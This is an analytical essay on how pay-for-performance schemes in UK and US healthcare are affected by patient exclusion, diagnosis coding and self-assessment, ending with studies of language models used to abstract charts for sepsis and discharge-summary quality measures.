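Practices that miss a target may have more patients who are hard to treat, and so would legitimately exclude more of them. Gravelle and colleagues adjusted for illness, deprivation and ethnicity in each practice's population, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the version published two years later, they concluded that providers "acted on denominators as well as numerators". They also found a good deal of unselfish behavior. About 91 percent of practices exceeded the upper thresholds and could have treated 11.8 percent fewer patients without losing income.

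Other evidence supports this. Doran and colleagues report that practices recorded more refusals the year after missing the maximum payment. Roland cites a study in which exclusions rose after the target for flu vaccination was raised, by about 0.26 percent overall and by 0.5 percent at practices that had started further from the target. He also cites doctors who report using exclusions at the end of the payment year to reach targets they would otherwise miss.

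The studies that found little gaming and those that found some therefore disagree less than it appears. The first group described the typical practice, which excluded few patients. Gravelle and colleagues measured how much practices responded to money and found a real but modest response. On their figures, most exclusions would have happened without the financial incentive.

### Who was excluded, and what happened to them

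Early comparisons between practices showed little sign of discrimination. Boeckxstaens, De Smedt and colleagues (2011) reviewed the early studies in *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* and found that exclusion rates varied little with sex or social position. Later Scottish data are less reassuring. Lowrie, McConnachie and colleagues (2017) found in *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* that the odds of a patient being recorded as refusing care were about twice as high at practices in the most deprived areas as in the least deprived. In Scotland that category includes people who didn't answer three invitations, so it covers patients the practice failed to reach as well as those who chose to refuse care.

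Differences are larger between individual patients. Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2016), in *Associations between exemption and survival outcomes in the UK's primary care pay-for-performance*, followed 2.46 million patients at 644 practices. Not counting exclusions for logistical reasons, practices excluded about 19 percent of patients with a relevant condition from at least one measure each year. This is much higher than the practice rates because it counts patients excluded from any measure, and because national figures drop an exclusion if the patient later meets the target. Patients with four or more conditions had 69 times the odds of a clinical exclusion compared with patients who had one. Part of that difference arises because patients with more conditions qualify for more measures and so can be excluded from more. Frailty and competing illnesses are also valid grounds for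 exclusion.

Excluded patients were more likely to die. After adjustment for age, sex, smoking, deprivation and 16 conditions, the risk of death in the following year was 37 percent higher for patients with a clinical exclusion than for patients without one, and 20 percent higher for those who had refused care. Roland suggests that doctors may have excluded people near the end of life, who may sensibly have declined tests and treatment. Another possibility Roland raises is that some patients missed care that would have kept them alive.

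Kontopantelis and colleagues could not tell these apart, but they did check whether doctors had given up on excluded patients with diabetes. On average, 48 percent of these patients met the standard anyway. The figure was 80 percent for blood pressure measurement but only 8 percent for treatment of early signs of kidney damage. So excluded patients usually still received routine monitoring, but they often went without treatment. The high figure for monitoring may also mean that practices were too quick to exclude people.

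I think unrecorded illness explains much of the difference in death rates. A list of conditions shows that a patient has heart failure but not how severe it is, which her doctor knows. Missed treatment could still harm some patients, and this kind of study would not find that harm.

If exclusions were abolished, doctors might drop patients whom they now keep but leave out of the percentages they are scored on. Roland points to reports from the United States of doctors dropping patients who did not follow advice.

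### Why risk adjustment leaves the motive in place

The dialysis measures of waste removal counted the share of patients who met a standard, without adjusting for patients' risk. Risk adjustment is the usual remedy for patient selection, and it should leave surgeons no reason to avoid sicker patients. But researchers found signs that surgeons in New York were avoiding sick patients even though its published death rates were adjusted for risk.

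But risk adjustment works on averages. Suppose 300 patients look identical in the records, and the formula gives each a 4 percent chance of dying in surgery. The surgeon, who has met them, can see that 100 are frail. The frail patients' true risk is 8 percent, and the other 200 patients' is 2 percent. If she operates on everyone, she should expect 12 deaths, as the formula predicts, and her score is average. If she turns away the frail patients, the formula predicts 8 deaths among the remaining 200, but she should expect only 4. She now appears to be twice as good as the average surgeon, though her technique has not changed.

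In general, a patient raises or lowers a provider's score by the difference between the patient's true risk and the risk the formula assigns. A well-built formula makes these differences cancel out across everyone with the same recorded characteristics, but not for each person. A provider who can guess the direction of the difference can therefore gain by choosing which patients to treat. This also makes some patients more attractive than they should be. For example, a man with many serious diagnoses who is doing well can raise a provider's score because the formula overestimates his risk.

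Studies of other payment schemes support this. Bertuzzi and colleagues cite research on US health insurance, including Medicare Advantage, as evidence that companies can profit by choosing people whose risk scores fit them poorly. They also cite work on bonuses for cutting treatment costs, which led providers to select the cheaper patients within a risk group. The British death rates are also consistent with this. If the patients doctors excluded were more likely to die even after adjustment for 16 conditions, the doctors probably knew something about them that the recorded diagnoses did not capture.

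Adding more factors to the formula weakens the motive to turn patients away. If the formula in the surgical example included frailty, the surgeon would gain nothing by rejecting frail patients. She would still gain by acting on anything else she knew that the formula left out, such as whether a patient has someone at home to look after him. The motive grows again if the provider's knowledge improves faster than the formula, for instance through a better prediction tool.

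## How much measured improvement comes from the records alone?

Risk adjustment uses only the illness that providers record. A hospital can therefore improve its score by recording more illness, without changing which patients it takes or how it treats them. The following example is invented and simplified.

A hospital discharges 100 heart failure patients, and 22 of them return within 30 days. The formula gives patients a 25 percent chance of returning if their claims list kidney disease and 15 percent if they don't. The claims list it for 50 patients, so the expected number of returns is 12.5 plus 7.5, or 20. The next year the hospital discharges 100 similar patients, and again 22 return, but its coders have searched the charts and listed kidney disease for 70 patients.

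| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who returned | 22 | 22 |
| Patients with recorded kidney disease | 50 | 70 |
| Expected returns | 20 | 22 |
| Ratio | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The hospital has gone from 10 percent worse than expected to average without changing its care. Its ratio falls by the same amount whether or not the 20 additional patients had kidney disease. Medicare's real formula has many more factors and uses a predicted rate in place of the raw count, but extra diagnoses also lower the ratio there.

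A hospital's gain from recording more illness depends on adding codes faster than other hospitals do. CMS compares each hospital with an average hospital whose patients have the same recorded illnesses, so if every hospital added codes at the same rate, their readmission ratios would hardly change. But researchers usually calculate the national trend with one formula for all years, so if hospitals everywhere record more illness, the adjusted readmission rate falls even when just as many patients return.

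### Readmissions and the longer claim form

Hospitals recorded more illness after Congress created the readmissions penalty in 2010. Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues compared 3,259 hospitals subject to the penalty with 1,115 that were not, using 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014. According to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, the number of secondary diagnoses (conditions other than the main reason for the stay) rose by 39 percent at hospitals subject to the penalty and 20 percent at the others. The researchers attributed 63 percent of the fall in readmissions to how hospitals coded diagnoses.

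They did not conclude that hospitals had cheated. Andrew Ryan, a co-author, said that hospitals may have recorded too little before the program rather than too much afterward. He added that providers and health plans have a long history of raising coded severity when it pays them to.

In 2019, Ody, Msall and colleagues offered a more ordinary explanation in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*: a change in the electronic form that most hospitals used to bill Medicare. Until the end of 2010, the form had room for nine diagnoses, plus a tenth space for the cause of an injury. From January 2011, a new version had room for 25. In November 2010, 81 percent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, 15 percent did, and 70 percent listed eleven or more.

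Patients can't have become that much sicker in two months. Hospitals also don't seem to have been searching for extra diagnoses to avoid a penalty. If they had been, they would have had reason to lengthen short lists too, but the share of admissions with eight or fewer diagnoses barely moved.

To measure the effect of the new claim form, Ody and colleagues calculated each patient's risk twice, once with every code on the previous year's claims and once with only the first nine on each claim. The two sets of adjusted readmission rates were almost identical until December 2010 and then separated. With all the codes, adjusted readmission rates fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster between April 2010 and September 2012 than they had before the law. With nine codes they fell 0.54 points a year faster, so the form accounted for 48 percent of the apparent change. The researchers assumed that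 hospitals would have reported the same first nine codes on the old form. That seems reasonable, since hospitals put the diagnoses that most increased risk near the top of the list both before and after the switch.

The longer form also helps explain why coding rose more at hospitals that faced the penalty. Their patients with the targeted conditions already had more diagnoses, so the old limit had cut off more diagnoses there. The longer form would have produced a larger rise at these hospitals even if none of them had responded to the penalty.

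To game this formula, a hospital would also have to code more heavily at earlier visits, before anyone knew which patients would later come in with heart failure. CMS draws a patient's risk factors mostly from claims in the 12 months before the stay and ignores many diagnoses that appear only on the claim for the stay itself.

The decline that remained after the correction, about 1.35 percentage points over 30 months, is not clearly due to the penalty either. Ody and colleagues found proportionally similar declines for conditions the program did not target and at small rural hospitals it did not cover. They conclude that the penalty either had no effect or led to a system-wide reduction about half as large as earlier estimates.

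Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, looked for the same jump in 48 million discharges from 2,850 hospitals. They sorted diagnoses into the broad illness categories Medicare uses for risk adjustment. On January 1, 2011, the average number of categories per discharge rose abruptly by 18 percent. The rise was nearly the same for conditions subject to the penalty (17.7 percent) as for other conditions (17.9 percent), which again suggests that the form caused it.

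Sukul and colleagues also tested whether the extra diagnoses reflected patients' real illnesses. Invented diagnoses should not help predict which patients return to the hospital. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, adding the recorded illnesses improved predictions by 3.8 points before the change and 4.7 points after it. The extra codes therefore contained some real information, though not much.

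The form explains only part of the increase in recorded categories. They rose from 1.70 per discharge in 2008 to 2.67 in 2015, and the January jump makes up only about a third of that. Once hospitals qualified for federal payments for adopting electronic records, they recorded more categories for conditions under the penalty and slightly fewer for other conditions, which looks more like a response to money. But the severity weight that determines Medicare's payment for a stay fell for the same targeted patients, and a hospital coding for revenue would not have wanted that.

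Gilstrap, Wadhera and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Diagnosis Code Expansion and Changes in 30-Day Risk-Adjusted Outcomes*, disagree that the form distorted readmission rates. They analyzed 2.2 million admissions for heart attack and heart failure from 2009 to 2013, with and without the nine-code limit. In hospital claims alone, the average heart failure patient had 18.8 diagnosis codes before the change and 26.0 after it. But many codes fall into the same category of illness, so the number of categories rose only from 4.7 to 5.1. The rise was smaller still when they included outpatient claims, which already contained some of the missing diagnoses. Limiting the codes changed the adjusted readmission rates by less than 0.2 percentage points.

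Ody and colleagues used outpatient claims too, so those cannot explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that they included pneumonia, which Gilstrap and colleagues left out. Another is that Gilstrap's formula had a separate term for each year, which could absorb part of a change that reached every hospital at once. Estimates of coding's share of the decline run from almost nothing to 63 percent. The evidence is clearest for the figure of about half, because the two sets of rates separated just when the form changed. Little of that half looks like deliberate gaming.

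Raw readmission rates are a simpler check because they do not depend on recorded illness. They were roughly flat after 2014, according to MedPAC, while adjusted rates kept falling. The raw rate for heart failure stayed between 21.3 and 21.6 percent from 2014 to 2017, so any improvement in those years appears only after adjustment.

MedPAC thinks some of that improvement is real because the patients still admitted were sicker, the same reason it gave for the rise in heart failure deaths. The share of heart failure patients who went home without home health care, a figure that does not depend on coding, fell from 49.1 percent in 2010 to 45.1 percent in 2017. MedPAC says it is difficult to separate exactly how much of the improvement is real and how much comes from fuller coding.

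### Moving patients to another diagnosis

Recording more secondary diagnoses raises a hospital's expected number of bad outcomes, and choosing a different principal diagnosis can take a patient out of the measure. CMS's pneumonia measures used to count only patients whose principal diagnosis was pneumonia. A patient with severe pneumonia may also have sepsis or respiratory failure, and the hospital can often justify listing either one as the principal diagnosis instead.

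Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients with pneumonia. Ten of the 20 severely ill patients die, as do 9 of the other 180, for a death rate of 9.5 percent. If the hospital lists sepsis first for the 20 severe cases, the pneumonia death rate drops to 9 out of 180, or 5 percent. Risk adjustment based on patients' earlier illnesses would remove little of this gain, because the severe patients may have had the same medical history as the rest.

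Sjoding, Iwashyna and colleagues (2015), in *Gaming Hospital-Level Pneumonia 30-Day Mortality and Readmission Measures by Legitimate Changes*, simulated this kind of recoding with Medicare patients and found that it could improve hospitals' apparent results. Hospitals could recode this way without breaking a rule or entering a false diagnosis, so an auditor who compared each claim with its chart would find nothing wrong.

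Real hospitals also differed in how they coded these patients. Michael Rothberg of the Cleveland Clinic and his colleagues found that the differences skewed death rates and hospital rankings, according to MDedge's *Coding practices could bias pneumonia mortality rates hospital rankings*. They also found that hospitals had changed over time how they coded their sickest pneumonia patients.

National counts changed as one would expect if hospitals were relabeling pneumonia as sepsis. Sukul and colleagues found that discharges with pneumonia as the principal diagnosis fell from about 325,000 in 2008 to 259,000 in 2014, while those for sepsis rose from 228,000 to 410,000. Even if every missing pneumonia case had been recoded as sepsis, that would explain just over a third of the rise in sepsis. The shift also began before the readmissions penalty. *Pneumonia hospitalisations in Scotland following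 the introduction of pneumococcal conjugate vaccination* cites earlier American research in which pneumonia codes declined between 2003 and 2009, partly offset by increases in codes for sepsis and respiratory failure.

Relabeling did not produce the fall in pneumonia readmissions. *Changes in coding of pneumonia and impact on the hospital readmission reduction* (2019) tested this by calculating the trend under two definitions. The narrow definition matched the original measure and counted 2.3 million discharges. The broad one added certain sepsis cases and pneumonia from inhaled food or fluid, bringing the total to 3.6 million discharges. If hospitals had lowered the rate by moving their worst cases to sepsis, adding those cases back should have shrunk the decline. The decline was slightly larger under the broad definition, at 1.28 percentage points a year compared with 1.07 under the narrow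 one.

This result and Rothberg's can both be right, because this one concerns the national trend and Rothberg's concerns how hospitals rank against each other. A hospital that lists sepsis first more often than its neighbors will look better by comparison, whatever the national trend. CMS switched to the broad definition in October 2015, which removes much of that advantage.

Reported death rates can change when patients are classified differently, even if no hospital is trying to influence the rates. In 2016, new coding advice directed hospitals to list chronic lung disease first when a patient had both a flare-up of it and a lung infection. Within a year, according to MedPAC, cases with chronic lung disease as the principal diagnosis rose by 71,000 and pneumonia cases fell by 50,000. Reported death rates rose for both conditions, but the death rate for the two combined fell from 14.0 to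 13.9 percent. MedPAC's explanation is that the patients who moved were probably less likely to die than other pneumonia patients but more likely to die than other patients with chronic lung disease, so reclassifying them raised the death rate in both groups.

### Home health agencies that rate their own patients

Home health agencies, which send nurses and therapists to patients' homes, have more control over their results than hospitals, which cannot decide for themselves whether a patient was readmitted. More than 4 million Americans use these agencies each year, according to Li and Chahal's *Financial Rewards Tied to Quality Measures Lead Home Health Agencies to Exaggerate* (2023).

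In 2016, CMS began paying agencies by their scores in randomly chosen states, so the comparison with the other states is stronger than any available for the hospital programs. According to *Pay-for-performance in health care*, the registration of a study of the program, agencies' own staff reported whether patients had improved in walking, bathing, getting in and out of bed, breathing, pain and managing their medicines. Other measures came from patient surveys.

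Li (2022), in *Value-Based Payments in Health Care*, found that the program raised the measures that agencies reported themselves by about one percentage point in its first year. Scores rose more where the financial incentive was larger. Li found that changes in how agencies coded patients explained the entire gain, even though researchers usually take this pattern as a sign that an incentive is working.

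Measures of improvement are especially easy to influence because they compare two ratings that both come from the agency, rather than from a laboratory or an outside examiner. The agency can show progress by rating a patient as more disabled at the start or less disabled at the end.

CMS's *Evaluation of the HHVBP Model*, the official report on the program's first three years, is more favorable. It credits the program with modest improvements in the outcomes that agencies assessed themselves, but found no evidence of an effect on patients' experience of care. It also found that Medicare's spending grew more slowly in the states chosen for the program, largely because of lower spending on hospitals and skilled nursing facilities. Agencies don't bill for that care, so the slower growth is better evidence of a real effect than their own ratings. The report counts the rise in self-assessed outcomes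 as a benefit of the program, while Li's analysis suggests that the rise came from coding, at least in the first year.

### What disappeared when England stopped paying

The effect of money on records can also be seen when payment stops. In 2014, England stopped paying for a group of indicators in the QOF, its payment scheme for general practices. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018) used electronic records from 2010 to 2017 to track 12 of these indicators and 6 that still earned payment. The records came from 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients.

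Recorded quality fell for all 12 indicators in the first year, and the six that practices were still paid for changed little. The size of the fall depended heavily on how the information got into the record:

- A doctor or nurse has to enter lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure by hand. The share of patients with recorded advice fell by 62.3 percentage points.
- Laboratory results update the record automatically. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points, and cholesterol control in patients with heart disease fell by 10.7 points.

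A practice may still advise a patient to exercise without recording it, but it can't easily do a blood test without leaving a result. The drop in laboratory measures is therefore good evidence that practices changed the care they gave, as Minchin and colleagues conclude. They think changes in documentation probably account for part of the overall decline.

It is harder to say how large that part was. If advice had declined only as much as thyroid testing, about 50 of the 62 points would come from missing entries and 12 from missing advice. That is a rough guess, because advice takes time in a consultation and may be easier to drop than a routine test.

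It is also unclear from the figures which set of records was more accurate. While the payments lasted, some doctors may have ticked the box after a passing remark about diet. Afterward, others may have given full advice and recorded nothing. A model reading the notes would have the same problem, since it could not detect advice that a doctor gave but didn't record. Laboratory results are less prone to this problem, but they cover only a small part of what doctors do.

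### Medicare Advantage, where diagnoses bring in money directly

Under the readmissions penalty, an extra diagnosis has an indirect and delayed effect on a hospital's income. The link is much closer for private insurers in Medicare Advantage, because CMS gives each member a risk score based on recorded diagnoses and pays the insurer more for a higher score. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for each service, so they have less reason to list every condition a patient has.

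Coding intensity is the number and severity of diagnoses that a provider or insurer records for comparable patients. People who join private plans may be healthier or sicker than those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups does not measure differences in coding intensity. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton dealt with this problem in *Upcoding* (2020) by looking at whole counties. They found that a county's average risk score rose as people moved from traditional Medicare into private plans. It would have stayed the same if the type of coverage had no effect on recorded illness. They estimated that private plan members' risk scores were 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare.

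More recent figures fall within that range. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) puts the excess at about 14 percent in 2024 and projects about 10 percent for 2026. By law, CMS must cut the scores by at least 5.9 percent to offset the difference, and it has never cut them by more. Coding raises a score that would be 1.00 in traditional Medicare to about 1.10, and the cut lowers it to about 1.04. MedPAC expects the remaining 4 percent to cost Medicare $22 billion in 2026.

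That is part of the extra $76 billion, or 14 percent, that MedPAC projects Medicare will spend on members of private plans in 2026, compared with what it would spend if they were in traditional Medicare. MedPAC attributes $57 billion of this to favorable selection, which means that people whose risk scores overestimate their costs are more likely to join private plans. The same gap between true and predicted risk could tempt a surgeon to turn away frail patients, but favorable selection can occur without any insurer choosing its members. On these figures, selection costs Medicare more than twice as much as coding does.

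The cut is the same for every insurer, although some code more heavily than others. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans that lost more from the cut than they gained from extra coding. Eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent above the level of traditional Medicare. Insurers that code heavily can spend the extra money on benefits that attract more members, so the uniform cut puts insurers that code less at a disadvantage. MedPAC also says that more complete records, fraudulent diagnoses, and other causes all contribute to the higher scores, and that the available data are often not enough to separate them.

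Insurers dispute the estimates. Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, a trade report, includes an industry statement that calls them inaccurate and says they leave out the program's value to patients and taxpayers. CMS leaders also published different estimates of coding earlier in 2026. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* defends the $76 billion as an answer to the narrower question of what Medicare would pay if the same people were in traditional Medicare. The objection about value is reasonable because the extra payments fund benefits that members want, but it does not show that the members are as sick as their scores imply.

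CMS phased in a new risk formula between 2024 and 2026 to reduce the effect of differences in coding. MedPAC estimates that it lowered the excess by 2.9 percentage points in each of those years. This is the main evidence that a program owner can make extra coding less profitable without inspecting individual charts.

Insurers review members' medical charts and send CMS diagnoses that appear on no claim. CMS calls these submissions unlinked chart review records when the diagnosis isn't tied to a particular visit or service. Under CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), diagnoses from unlinked records will no longer count toward risk scores in 2027, except for people who switch insurers. Diagnoses from audio-only appointments will not count either. CMS expects the chart review change to reduce payments by 1.53 percent on average, and by more for insurers that rely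 heavily on these records.

CMS dropped its plan to recalculate the risk formula using diagnoses from 2023 and costs from 2024. It will keep the current formula, which uses data from 2018 and 2019, to give insurers more time to adjust. It will also keep the coding cut at the legal minimum of 5.9 percent, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. In January, CMS proposed an average payment increase of 0.09 percent, and it received nearly 47,000 comments. The final increase is 2.48 percent, or more than $13 billion.

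That figure leaves out the growth in risk scores. CMS expects them to rise by another 2.5 percent in 2027 because of the underlying trend in coding, which brings the total increase to 4.98 percent. One year of that trend would more than cancel the savings from excluding unlinked chart reviews. The new rule also requires only that a diagnosis come from a visit, which doesn't establish that the patient has the condition. An insurer that used to find diagnoses in old charts can encourage doctors to record them during appointments, and software that drafts clinical notes makes recording them easier.

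## How well does AI score hospitals, and who runs it?

Hospitals have begun to use language models to read patients' records for the quality measures that require it, a task called chart abstraction. The best-studied example is SEP-1, the sepsis measure used in the San Diego trial.

### Reading a chart for SEP-1

A patient passes SEP-1 only if staff completed every step that applied to her on time. The steps include taking blood cultures, giving antibiotics and measuring lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Some patients with low blood pressure or septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, should also get 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 liters for a 70-kilogram person. A patient who received everything except a required second lactate test fails, just like a patient who received nothing.

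The reader also has to work out when severe sepsis began, known as time zero, because the deadlines run from then. Time zero depends on when the notes first mention a suspected infection and when test results first show a failing organ. A reader who overlooks one line can set it hours too late and reach a different verdict on the same care. At the end of the 63 steps, the reader classifies the case as a pass, a fail or outside the measure.

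People do this inconsistently. Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, cite an earlier comparison of three reviewers at three hospitals, who agreed on time zero in only 36 percent of cases. Their agreement on whether patients passed had a kappa of 0.39. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

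kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The National Quality Forum advises measure developers to avoid data with a kappa below 0.41. On that evidence, SEP-1 was already a weak basis for payment before AI was used to review charts.

Manual chart review is also slow and covers few patients. At UC San Diego, analysts from an outside vendor read each chart, nurses checked the analysts' work and a physician made the final review. CMS requires a sample of at least 20 cases a month. From January to May 2022 the health system reported 100 cases, but only 38 of those patients belonged in the measure, which is too few to show whether care is getting better or worse.

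### The pilot on 100 charts

For the 2024 pilot, Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues rewrote the 63-step flowchart as an ordinary computer program that takes test results and drug records directly from the electronic record. When a step depends on a doctor's notes, the program splits them into 1,000-character passages and gives the six that best match the question to a language model, along with CMS's instructions for that step. Once the model answers, the program moves on. Because the verdict still comes from CMS's rule, anyone who doubts it can trace it to a particular step.

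The researchers ran the system on the 100 cases that the health system had already reported. It put 90 of them in the same category as the human readers did, for a kappa of 0.82. Chance alone would have produced about 44 percent agreement, mostly because so many cases fell outside the measure.

A physician who chairs the health system's sepsis committee then examined the ten disagreements and sided with the model in four. If the human readers were right about the other six, and the model and the readers were right wherever they agreed, the model made six mistakes in 100 charts and the humans made four. The physician also checked a random tenth of the charts on which they agreed and found no errors, but that was only about nine charts.

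Human readers tended to overlook evidence in the chart, while the model tended to infer too much from it. The readers twice missed a clearly recorded suspicion of infection and once missed an abnormal clotting test that signaled organ failure. The model once confused palliative radiation, which relieves symptoms, with a decision to give comfort care only, which excludes a patient from the measure. In another case it concluded from thin evidence that doctors were already treating an infection before severe sepsis began.

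A sample of 100 charts from one health system gives only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy. The margin of error for kappa extended down to 0.71, well above the 0.39 that human reviewers achieved in the earlier comparison, though the two figures come from different charts and reviewers. The pilot's model was small enough to run on a single graphics card, and much stronger models now exist, so accuracy will probably improve. But a better model can't settle cases where the rule itself is ambiguous.

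### What changed in the randomized trial

For the 2026 trial, Boussina and colleagues used another small model, ran it three times on each question and took the majority answer. Over seven months, the physicians treated 301 patients who met the criteria. Compliance was 13 percentage points higher among physicians who received prompt feedback than in the comparison group (confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4 points). About 20 percent of patients in each group went to intensive care.

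The published counts show that most of the gain came from the fluid step. In the comparison group 35 patients failed, 16 of them on fluid. In the feedback group 30 failed, 3 of them on fluid. Fluid failures made up 13.2 percent of all patients in the comparison group and 1.7 percent in the feedback group. Without them, the failure rates would have been 16.2 percent and 15.4 percent. Physicians who received feedback were no better than their colleagues at taking cultures, giving antibiotics or measuring lactate.

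Physicians can satisfy the fluid step by giving the full dose or by recording a reason to give less, and the doses help show which change improved the results. Boussina and colleagues report that 38 of 57 patients in the comparison group and 54 of 73 in the feedback group received the full dose, which leaves 19 in each group who received less. If the fluid step applied to exactly these 130 patients, 16 of the 19 failed in the comparison group and only 3 of the 19 failed in the feedback group. The other 16 in the feedback group must have passed because a physician recorded a reason. On this reading, extra fluid explains at most about a quarter of the difference on the fluid step, and recorded reasons explain the rest. This is an estimate, since the published figures do not match doses to verdicts for each patient.

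Physicians who record a reason for giving less fluid are not necessarily gaming the score. Heart failure and kidney failure are both good reasons, and the comparison group had slightly more patients with chronic heart or kidney disease. Physicians in that group probably had good reasons as often as those in the other group but did not record them, in which case their scores were unfairly low. But physicians who gave too little fluid without a good reason can also learn what to write to pass. Only a review of those charts could show whether the reason guided the decision or was added afterward, and the trial did not include one.

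The feedback encouraged both responses. The emails about failed cases explained how to improve "care or documentation", and some physicians also got a phone call from the director of the hospital's sepsis program. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of the model, emails, phone calls and attention from a senior colleague. Boussina and colleagues cite a review in which feedback on performance, mostly without AI, increased adherence to the desired practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

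Scores can rise by more than that without any model. *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures* (Nassem, 2025) describes a community teaching hospital that tried an electronic order set and then monthly education for trainee doctors, and missed its target both times. It then required staff to fill in a paper sheet for every patient with signs of sepsis, recording the time of each test and treatment. Compliance rose from 54 percent in the three months before the sheet to 77 percent in the three months after. Length of stay did not change significantly. A before-and-after comparison at one hospital is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but as in San Diego, the score improved when doctors had to record more, and there was no sign that patients did better.

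### Doubts about the trial

Two physicians who rated the trial by Boussina and colleagues for KT+, a research-rating service at McMaster University, had reservations about its design. One noted that physicians in the trial knew which group they were in, which could have affected the patients they selected. This reviewer saw a possible sign of that in the uneven group sizes, with 180 patients in the feedback group and 121 in the comparison group.

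Much of the imbalance arose because the groups lost different numbers of physicians. Each group began with 33, but some physicians left the department and others had no eligible patients, so the analysis covered 30 in the feedback group and 23 in the comparison group. Boussina and colleagues also attribute the imbalance to differences in how many shifts physicians worked.

The concern is still partly valid because the trial included patients based on a sepsis diagnosis in the clinical record. A physician who expects an email about every sepsis case could start diagnosing sepsis more readily in mild infections, which are easier to treat according to the rule. The data on patients' condition don't clearly show that this happened. A smaller share of the feedback group had septic shock (18.9 percent versus 23.1 percent), but a larger share died (13.9 percent versus 10.7 percent), and either difference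 could be due to chance.

The other reviewer doubted that the trial had randomized groups of patients instead of individuals (cluster randomization). This objection looks mistaken, because the researchers randomized physicians and accounted for the grouping of patients by physician. The reviewer was right that the trial was too small to detect differences in outcomes.

The 92 percent agreement between the model and expert reviewers should also be discounted somewhat. The reviewers were three members of the study team, and they appear to have checked the model's answers instead of scoring the charts blind. One of them was the sepsis director who phoned physicians about their failures. The team also kept improving the system during the trial as errors were found, so the figure applies to a model closely supervised by the people who built it. The reviewers looked at the cases that belonged in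 the measure, so they may have missed patients whom the model wrongly left out.

According to UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026), three of the researchers co-founded and own shares in Clairyon, a digital health start-up, and an award to the company paid for part of the trial. The university reviewed the arrangement under its conflict-of-interest policies. The researchers had set up the trial as a quality improvement project, so they registered it only afterward, at the journal's request.

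Even so, the main result stands, and scores rise when doctors quickly learn from the scorer why they failed. How much of such a rise reflects better care may depend on when doctors get the feedback. In the trial it came at discharge, so it could only affect how physicians treated and documented later patients. UC San Diego Health says the software can often review a chart while the patient is still in the hospital. A doctor who learns then that the fluid step is incomplete can still give the fluid, which would help a patient who needs it, or add the missing sentence to the chart, which takes less time.

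### Grading 107,000 discharge summaries

A project at Salford Royal Hospital in England used a model to make judgments rather than extract information. The hospital had spent four years trying to improve its discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's own doctor what happened in the hospital and what to do next. Clinicians graded about 47 summaries a month, spending more than eight minutes on each.

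For *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (2026), Hudson, James and colleagues trained a language model on 1,876 of these graded summaries. It learned to predict whether a clinician would rate each of three sections "perfect": the actions for the patient's doctor, the medication changes, and the advice for patients and carers. It then graded 107,000 summaries in about 14 minutes.

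The larger sample removed much of the noise. If 70 percent of summaries are truly perfect, a sample of 47 will often give a figure from 57 to 83 percent, while a sample of 1,000 will usually fall within 3 points of the truth. The clinicians' monthly figures dipped at the end of 2019, but the dip disappeared when the model graded 1,000 summaries a month. Hudson and colleagues think some of the project's apparent successes may also have been chance.

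The model's performance varied by section. On F1, which falls when a model misses perfect sections or wrongly calls others perfect, it scored 95 percent for the doctor's actions, 93 percent for patient advice and 87 percent for medication changes. The medication score makes the model look better than it was, because clinicians had rated about 90 percent of those sections perfect. If the test cases resembled the rest, a program that called every medication section perfect would have been right about 90 percent of the time, while the model was right 85 percent of the time. Given one perfect and one imperfect medication section, the model would rank them correctly only 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

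More than 20 clinicians did the original grading, and nobody measured how well they agreed. A model trained on their grades inherits any inconsistency. Hudson and colleagues also warn that accuracy may drift if doctors start to write differently, and they recommend regular checks by hand. They argue that a model used to track trends does not need perfect accuracy, which is reasonable for a hospital checking whether its training sessions work. But if money depended on the grades, doctors would have a reason to change how they write.

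### When the hospital runs its own scorer

In Salford and San Diego, hospitals used the models to score themselves. This is harmless when the purpose is improvement, because a hospital gains nothing by deceiving itself, but it matters more when the hospital is paid based on its score.

The National Quality Forum expects much the same arrangement for measures tied to payment. In its draft guidance of September 2025, a developer designs the measure and the program owner sets the standards, but the organization being measured installs the model, tests it and adapts it to local records, usually with a vendor's help. Hospitals already score themselves, since they employ or hire the people who abstract their charts, and the Forum notes that those people interpret the rules differently. But a hospital would rarely pay people to read every chart five times, whereas a model can do that cheaply, and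 its settings are easier to adjust than a person's judgment.

A language model can give different answers to the same question about the same chart, and the Forum warns that hospitals may report the most favorable one unless the program owner forbids it. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis patients. The model always passes 70 of them, always fails 10, and passes each of the other 20 half the time. If the model reads each chart once, the expected score is 80. If the hospital runs it three times on each chart and reports a pass whenever any run gives one, the expected score rises to 87.5, even though no one has altered a record or lied about a patient.

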